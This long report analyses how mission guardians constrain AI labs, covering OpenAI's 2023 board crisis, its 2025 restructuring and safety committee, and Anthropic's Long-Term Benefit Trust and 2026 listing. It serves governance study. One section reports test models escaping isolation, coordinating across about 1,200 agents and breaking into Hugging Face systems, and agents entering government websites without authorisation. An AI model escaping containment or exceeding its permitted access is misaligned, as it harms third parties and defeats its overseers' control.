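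It is also unclear whether the board had the authority to make this decision. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision was neither nonpartisan nor part of the historical mission, because the company had sold ice cream in Israel for decades and had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever do business there. The directors reply in their brief that Unilever at first supported the decision and that the 2022 settlement confirmed their authority. An owner can resist guardians more easily if their biggest fight is over a decision they may not have had the authority to make.

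A fair assessment of the guardians would include the quiet years and compare everything they changed over 25 years with all the harm they caused. Investor-appointed directors would probably not have announced the end of Zinger's licence, but they would probably not have objected to closing the Waterbury factory either. The assessment is difficult because there is much less evidence of private successes than of public failures, which can leave thousands of pages of court documents.

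Van den Hoek (2025) gives a more favourable assessment in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a note in a New York University law journal. She compared several ways of protecting a mission and found formal control, such as the independent directors' hold on the Ben & Jerry's board, "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises. She thought caps on returns, general vetoes and mission statements in a company's articles gave little practical protection. She also argued that the founders had sealed the company's fate by selling it at all.

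Van den Hoek wrote before Magnum changed the bylaws in December 2025. Her conclusion holds up for the first 25 years, including four years of open conflict in which Unilever fought the independent directors but did not replace them. It holds up less well afterwards, because Magnum emptied the independent seats without the directors' consent. If the courts reject the new eligibility rules, formal control will look stronger again. For now, the case suggests that the security of a guardian's seats depends on the rules about who may occupy them.

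### Preparing to use the power

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman but had not prepared for the reaction. Better preparation might not have been enough, since his popularity and the investors' money would still have worked against the board. But four things could have improved its chances.

The board needed publishable evidence on the first day. "Not consistently candid" is a conclusion, and it gave employees who trusted Altman no facts to weigh against their own experience of him. An outside law firm could have collected dated examples and advised the directors which ones they could release without breaching confidences or risking a defamation suit. Former directors described Altman's conduct in court in 2026, so at least some of the material was fit to publish.

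OpenAI's board also needed a successor to Altman who had seen the evidence and firmly accepted the job. Murati ran the company for two days and then signed the letter against the board. Shear was an outsider whom few employees had any reason to follow. By contrast, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board, it had a former chief executive of the company ready to take over as chair.

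Staff support takes longer to build. A board needs the support of most of the people who can train the models and keep them running. Directors who meet senior researchers regularly, without the chief executive, will know before a vote whether those researchers are likely to stay. Directors can also reduce the financial pressure on staff. OpenAI's employees held stakes in the for-profit company, so a dismissal that threatened the company's value also put their savings at risk. A guarantee of pay and a promise to buy some of their shares at a recent price would have lowered the financial risk of waiting for the facts.

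The last requirement was a secure supply of computing power. Microsoft's job offer was a serious threat partly because Microsoft could give the departing researchers the computing power to continue their work. A lab's supply contract could require the supplier to keep providing computing on the same terms for at least 12 months after a change of chief executive. A second supplier and enough cash for a year would also help. None of this would stop a supplier from hiring the staff, and a promise not to hire them would be harder to get because competition law restricts such agreements.

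Preparing to dismiss a chief executive makes the plan harder to keep secret. Any lawyer, researcher or possible successor who knows about it might tell the chief executive, who then has time to win over a director. This was a particular danger at OpenAI, where losing one vote would have ended the attempt. A board with a majority of two or three can risk consulting more people, so guardians should fill vacancies with independent directors well before they expect a dispute.

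The Ben & Jerry's directors needed different preparation, because they never controlled the staff or the money. They could have asked a court to confirm their authority over the trademark before announcing anything, instead of suing after Unilever had transferred the rights. They also had empty seats. The agreement provided for nine independent directors, but only five voted on the 2022 lawsuit, and only three were left after the nine-year limit removed three in 2025.

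An AI funder can fix several of these weaknesses when it drafts the guardians' terms. The terms should let the guardians sue in their own names, at the company's expense, over any breach of their rights. The company should need the guardians' consent to change the directors' qualifications, term limits or code of conduct. The guardians should also have their own lawyers, website and budget, so they do not have to announce their decisions through a chief executive who opposes them. The Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them.

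Guardians can also start with a smaller step than dismissal. OpenAI's board could have required Altman to report every planned release in writing 30 days ahead, told senior staff about the rule, and made clear that it would dismiss him if he broke it. He might have complied, which would have solved part of the problem. If he had not, the board could have shown 770 employees a specific rule he had broken instead of asking them to accept a general loss of confidence.

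## Keeping control through a restructuring: OpenAI in 2025

A guardian's rights are usually set out in one company's legal documents. A restructuring replaces that company or rewrites its documents, so the parties have to carry each right over, exchange it for something else or drop it. New investors have a lot of influence over this choice because they can withhold their money until the terms suit them. The holder of an old right has often stopped funding the company by then, and executives may see the right as an obstacle to raising money the company badly needs.

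In spring 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, more than 500 times what Musk had donated.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first outside investors. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

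The nonprofit managed the for-profit arm directly, and the arm's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided that nobody should sell it.

Investors had reason to want a different structure. The caps limited their profits, and the board that controlled their money had no duty to them, as they learned when it fired Altman in 2023.

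### The December 2024 plan and its opponents

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would run its entire business. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in "sectors such as health care, education, and science", and would have no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was between 9% and 19% of the company, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan.

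The group had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise the campaign. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which is different from building it, so the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty to the public if they gave up control over how OpenAI developed AGI.

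This argument was shrewd because OpenAI could not answer it by offering more than $30 billion. OpenAI did later offer more, and Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two officials to reject a stake of $100 billion as well.

A separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April. On 5 May OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, although it would still remove the profit caps. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, the company accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work.

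According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its restructuring plan after "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, two months before OpenAI published the plan, and had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis.

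The reversal is good evidence of steering. OpenAI had published a plan, officials with legal power over the nonprofit opposed it, and OpenAI adopted a different one. A press release from Jennings' office gives her a lot of credit, as would be expected, but OpenAI has also acknowledged that it spent nearly a year in talks with the two offices. The campaigners gave the officials legal arguments and public support, though nobody has separated the campaigners' influence from the officials' own views. SoftBank's deadline may also have helped, because a lawsuit that lasted past December could have cost OpenAI billions, which gave it a strong reason to settle.

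The May plan still had a serious gap. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a second letter that the old company's directors had to put the mission first, whereas a PBC's directors normally balance it against other interests. The final terms required directors to put the mission first only in safety decisions.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The two states' conditions are very similar, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives most of them in full.

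The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and only its board can decide to give them up.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action. These are changing its stated mission, changing its governance guidelines, selling the business or its material assets, issuing more Class N shares, creating other shares that can vote for directors (with some exceptions for Class B stock), and making any amendment that would particularly harm the Class N holder. The last veto covers even amendments that come about through a merger, which a company could otherwise use to cancel a golden share.

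On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, even if delaying a release would cost billions.

This rule is weaker because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security issues", and because the mission does not mention safety. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that leaving safety out of the mission would make it hard to hold either board accountable for it.

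The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

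The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Only the state and OpenAI are parties, so an early donor who thought OpenAI had broken these terms could complain to the attorney general but probably could not sue under the agreement.

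The agreement also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. Delaware requires the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. The promise therefore has more backing than if it were only posted on a website, because the attorneys general can ask what OpenAI is doing to carry it out. It is still not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

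The table compares the nonprofit's position under the old structure, the first plan and the final terms.

| | 2019 company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit managed it | Nonprofit has only a minority stockholder's rights | Foundation appoints the directors |
| Decisions in which the mission comes first | All | None guaranteed | Safety and security only |
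| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Company decides | Company decides, subject to the safety committee |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Specific promises to the attorneys general | None | None | 20 |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Whether that was a fair exchange for its right to profits above the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received about $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. But if OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with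 $1.3 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new ones. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

Besides their financial value to the nonprofit, the caps limited investors' incentive to push for risky products. An investor who has reached a cap gains nothing from further growth, and so has no reason to press for a dangerous product that might bring it. The new structure removed this limit just as the sums involved became very large.

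The loss of AGI governance may matter even more. The Foundation can still stop a release on safety grounds, but it has lost the broader right to decide whether anyone should sell AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's wider rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

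### Nine directors with two jobs

Seven of the Foundation's eight directors joined the new company's board in October 2025. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the company wanted to "avoid fragmented governance" and to have the mission and commercial success "advance together".

Sharing directors between the two boards has some advantages. Directors who sit on both hear about the company's plans first-hand, which partly solves the lack of information that Weiss considers a basic weakness of outside guardians. Two separate boards might also give the chief executive conflicting instructions, or spend months fighting each other, as Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors did.

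But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and most of the people who hold that power are company directors themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. While reporting *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply.

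In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks that are its customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. After those appointments, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The company's own board decides whether such a tie prevents a director from being independent.

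In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer there. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government, so he is better placed than most outside directors to judge what the company's staff tell him.

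Christiano's appointment also met Delaware's demand for a second director who serves only the Foundation. California, in slightly different wording, called for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit, which arguably meant an existing director would leave the company's board. OpenAI had also written that a director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Instead it added a new director, so no existing director had to leave the company's board.

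A majority of the Foundation's eleven directors is six, so to remove a company director, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four people who work alongside that director.

Under the company's certificate, stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% stake means that holders of 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree to remove a director against its wishes. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors could remove a particularly cautious director this way but could not install their own candidate.

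### A stake that rewards growth

The Foundation's stake gives it a financial interest in OpenAI's share price. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of it bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. A delayed release that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the Foundation $19 billion on paper. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal about 19 years of grants at that rate.

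The warrant also gives the Foundation a less obvious incentive to favour riskier strategies. It grants the Foundation additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows the further the price rises beyond that. Suppose one strategy would certainly raise the price eightfold, while a riskier one had an equal chance of raising it fourteenfold or twofold. The Foundation's ordinary shares would have the same expected value under either strategy, but the warrant could pay out only under the riskier one, and that payout could be large.

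Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the safety committee favour speed. A similar problem existed before the warrant, because under the old structure the nonprofit gained most if profits went far beyond the caps. The directors also do not receive the Foundation's money themselves, and the rule on safety decisions bars them from considering it as stockholders' profit. But the rule does not clearly settle the case of a director who sincerely believes that another $50 billion for medical research would advance the mission.

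A funder designing such a structure could pay the guardian a fixed annual sum, adjusted for inflation, and put any shares in a separate charity. The guardian would then have enough money to do its work but no reason to care whether the share price rose.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. By September it was reviewing the safety assessment of a new model, o1. The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. California's agreement refers to this resolution, but OpenAI has not published it.

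In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 board had tried to, but his criticism was fair for the board that replaced it, since no public record then showed the new directors overruling management.

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models. He said many other releases had slipped because the committee wanted more information before its final review. He added that the company had not resisted.

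Kolter's sworn testimony is probably the best evidence that a mission guardian has changed a frontier team's release decisions, which vetoes and board seats usually don't cover. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The length matters because a company may accept a three-day delay but fight a three-month one.

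The committee's next known test went badly. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be kept separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

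OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers how the company develops models, so it could have demanded stricter isolation if it had known about the problem in June. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. A funder drafting similar powers should require the company to tell the committee within a day if a model escapes a test environment, and give the committee power to suspend internal testing as well as releases.

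The committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain could find no Foundation employees assigned to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in early 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

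The Foundation could fix this. Under California's agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Few guardians have such a strong right to resources. If the committee still has no staff, the Foundation's board has probably not asked for any, as one might expect when most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

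### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release, but Not For Private Gain had complained days earlier that the company was improvising them, because its written framework still specified no safeguards for models at that level. Without a written standard, the committee's own judgment mattered more than usual, but there is no public sign that it tried to stop the release.

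Later that month OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company made the decision and that its researchers raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

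The Associated Press report does not mention the committee. Committee members may have been involved privately, or managers may have stopped the model first because they expected the committee to object.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A safety funder would hope for such a delay, but like Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, it is not evidence that a guardian changed the company's mind.

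### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI may soon restructure again. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July appointments to a possible listing in 2027. In August, the company's finance chief told staff that it would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right depends only on its Class N shares. If bankers or large investors wanted to weaken the right, the Foundation would have to agree and give California 21 days' notice. That is much shorter than the first review, which took over a year. But the notice period starts only when the notice is complete, so an attorney general who is missing important facts can delay its start.

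The safety committee's position is less secure. California's agreement protects the committee's power to halt releases, but its wider approval right is in an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. The company must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment, but the amendment could already be in effect by then. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the Foundation's appointment power would survive a stock market listing. It wants the confirmation in OpenAI's first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October 2026.

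The Foundation should settle these points before OpenAI publishes its prospectus. It could ask the company to move the committee's powers into the certificate of incorporation and to publish the contract, so that new investors know about both when they buy. It should also hire its own lawyers and let Kolter and Christiano lead the negotiations, since the other nine directors would be bargaining with a company whose board they sit on.

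## Keeping control through a stock market listing: Anthropic in 2026

A stock market listing often ends the special rights of a company's early investors. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. None of its five classes of stock gives special powers to the people who backed it in 2021 out of concern about advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which never invested in Anthropic, elects most of the board, and the founders hold most of the general votes.

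### The investors of 2021

The early investors included Tallinn, who turned down a board seat, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Luke Muehlhauser, Tallinn's choice for the board, became a director but left in 2024, when the trust elected its first director.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account, sets out who elected each director shortly before the listing. The trust could elect four of the seven, and holders of common stock, mostly founders and staff, elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred stock together elected only one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that led a $450 million funding round in 2023. Tallinn and Moskovitz could at most help choose that director, along with many later investors who had put in far more money.

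The investors' director once had more power. Under an earlier certificate of incorporation, certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board (five votes on a board of seven). If Tallinn had wanted a say over model releases, a similar clause naming a safety investor's director would have been a good way to get it, but he would have had to ask for the clause in 2021.

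The lasting right went to the trust instead. At the close of the 2023 round, Anthropic created a new class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. For a safety funder, this has an advantage over holding the right itself, because the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas an investor who delayed a release would be delaying its own profits. But Tallinn and Moskovitz cannot tell the trustees what to do.

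### Who chooses the trustees

Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the original rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley teaches law at Yale, and all three advised Anthropic on the design, so they know the documents well but are not neutral.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, who then chose their own successors. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making an appointment. Each trustee serves a one-year term, and Zinner reports no limit on the number of terms. The short terms let trustees replace a colleague who does little work, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the rest.

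The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust had four members at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. None of them is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be a little harsh, since trustees can hire experts, although they have to recognise when they need one.

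The fifth seat has been empty since August 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its last holder, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust only that January. There is no sign he acted improperly, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A funder setting up a similar trust could bar trustees from working for the company until two years after they leave.

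The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources that are reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected or replace them, but it does not let the trust block a transfer.

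As Morley and colleagues explain, the company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. An investor that has kept its shares since 2021 should easily meet the time requirement, but may need to join with other stockholders to meet the size requirement. Outside donors and the public cannot sue.

### From one director to four

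At first the trust could elect one of five directors. It would gain a second seat and then a third, giving it a majority, either after set periods or once Anthropic had raised set amounts of money. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic had promised that trust-elected directors would be a majority by September 2027.

The funding trigger was clever because it gave Anthropic's trust more power as the company raised more money, whereas venture capitalists' special rights usually end when a company does very well. Other funders could use the same term without setting up a trust. For example, a donor could have the right to appoint one director, rising to two once the lab had raised $1 billion.

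But the trust was slow to use its rights. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. It filled the fourth seat on 14 April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. One of the other three trust-elected directors, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Trust-elected directors were therefore a majority of the board for less than seven weeks that spring.

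While Kreps's seat was empty, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the trust's directors had voted together against management on an ordinary matter, they would have lost.

Finding good directors takes time, especially ones with no ties to a competitor. But the terms could have made a vacancy less damaging. A guardian could have the right to appoint a temporary director within two weeks, perhaps from a list of people it had already checked. The chief executive should also lose the power to break ties while any of the guardian's seats is empty.

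### The investor removal clause

An investor removal clause, also called a kill switch, lets a large majority of stockholders end or change the guardians' powers without the guardians' consent. Morley and colleagues call Anthropic's clause a "failsafe".

Under the original terms, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to change the trust. The trustees could also agree on changes with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. If the trustees refused a change, a large enough majority of the stockholders could make it without them. The required majority would rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

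Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the required majority at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. An alternative route required separate majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Reports before the listing gave a threshold of 85%, which would let the trust's supporters save it with just over 15% of the votes, rather than the more than 25% needed under a 75% threshold.

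Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter, the law professors who warned that guardians may do too much, think this clause makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Because stockholders can end the trust, trustees have a good reason to explain an unpopular decision before making it. The clause may also make a trust easier to negotiate, because investors know they could end it if the guardians were destroying the company for no good reason. The Ben & Jerry's directors faced no comparable check when they announced the end of sales in Israeli-controlled territories.

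*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, raises the opposite worry. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post appeared before the listing, when the public knew much less about the rules.

The clause is a worry even if stockholders never use it. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for six months, and the delay would cut Anthropic's value by 20%, investors who normally disagree might all oppose it because they would all lose money. Even a threshold as high as 85% gives less protection when nearly all the voters have the same interest. The trustees might therefore drop the plan as soon as large investors started discussing it with each other.

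Another fear is that an activist investor could buy enough shares to abolish the trust, speed up the company's releases and sell the shares at a profit. This seems far-fetched at Anthropic's present size, because few buyers could afford even a tenth of the company, let alone most of it. The risk is more realistic for a smaller lab.

Votes on removal could grow more slowly than shareholdings, for example with the square root of the number of shares. A holder of 1 million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees who together held the same number, 10,000 each, would have 10,000 votes in total. But a large investor could get around the rule by dividing its shares among many companies, so the clause would need to count related holders as one.

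Fried and Reiter are right that it is hard to persuade investors to accept a guardian nobody can remove. But as the critics rightly point out, a removal vote is a weak safeguard if the voters all want the same thing. A removal clause is safest for the mission when many of the votes belong to people who care about something besides the share price. A safety investor's ordinary shares may be most useful in such a vote. Even 2% of the votes could decide whether the trust's supporters reach 15%, so an investor who sells all its shares also gives up votes that could help protect the trust.

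### The shares that Anthropic listed

Anthropic completed its offering on 20 November 2026, in which the public bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)). Existing stockholders sold some of these shares. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion in total.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
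| A | Public, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Before Class F, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They obtained it when the company was very valuable and investors were eager to buy. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who invested when the company needed them most, have no comparable right today.

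The listing also ended the separate elections for preferred and common stockholders:

| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | 4 |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | None |
| Common stockholders | 2 | None |
| All holders of general votes | None | 3 |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so they can fill all three non-trust seats. Outside investors have lost the one seat they used to fill by themselves.

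The public got very little voting power for its $93.5 billion. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares sold are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up together own about a third of the company in non-voting Class N shares. That leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the public bought around 10%. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, so the newly sold shares carry about 5%.

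Investors still wanted the shares. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, an article from when Anthropic first filed for a listing, suggested that the company's unusual governance could delay the sale and lower its value. But three days before the listing closed, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 each for 825 million shares. The company then sold more shares at a higher price, with the control terms unchanged. The price might have been higher still without the trust, and few labs are as attractive to investors as Anthropic. But a future team cannot easily argue that a mission guardian makes a large listing impossible.

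### Limits on the trust and the founders

The trust's four seats would normally let it replace the chief executive or adopt stricter rules for releases. But Zinner reports that filling one of the four requires additional approval. If someone other than the trust can refuse a candidate for that seat, the trust freely chooses only three directors, the same number as the founders. A funder reading such a clause should find out who gives the approval and what happens if they withhold it, because an empty seat would help whoever benefits from a tied vote.

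The trust's vetoes are also narrower than some reporting suggests. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust could block important decisions, in an article Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Before the listing, the certificate required the trust's consent to turn its Class T stock into ordinary shares. But Anthropic states in the prospectus that Class T stock generally has no vote on matters put to all stockholders. Popular AI pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release, it has to persuade the company's leaders or rely on the directors it elected.

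The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer list of vetoes, and its safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk with two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

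Employees may have more influence than their shareholdings suggest. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their special stock would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Staff who vote as a separate group could protect the mission from outside investors, but they could also side with the founders against the trust, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

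Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share, as Wise noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary stockholders in effect decide the matter. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour it, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes.

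The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. Until then, a very small group can keep control. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general votes.

This power does not depend on the founders' other shares. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but the Class F share will carry the same votes afterwards. Dario Amodei also votes the shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Giving stock to charity therefore need not reduce a founder's influence.

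The trust's right has no end date. When the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Stockholders will then find it harder to replace many of their directors at once. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company until that point, when he expects the trust to become the dominant power.

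Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. Amodei cannot choose trustees by herself, but she will learn of planned appointments in advance, even though the trust is meant to be independent of management.

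### How many votes it takes to remove the trust

Under the old 85% threshold, the founders' share could make it much harder to remove the trust. Suppose that before the listing, each of the seven founders had 1.9% of the votes that counted. Together they had 13.3%, slightly short of the more than 15% needed to save the trust on their own. The other stockholders had 86.7%, so they could remove the trust against the founders' wishes only if about 98% of their votes supported removal (85 ÷ 86.7).

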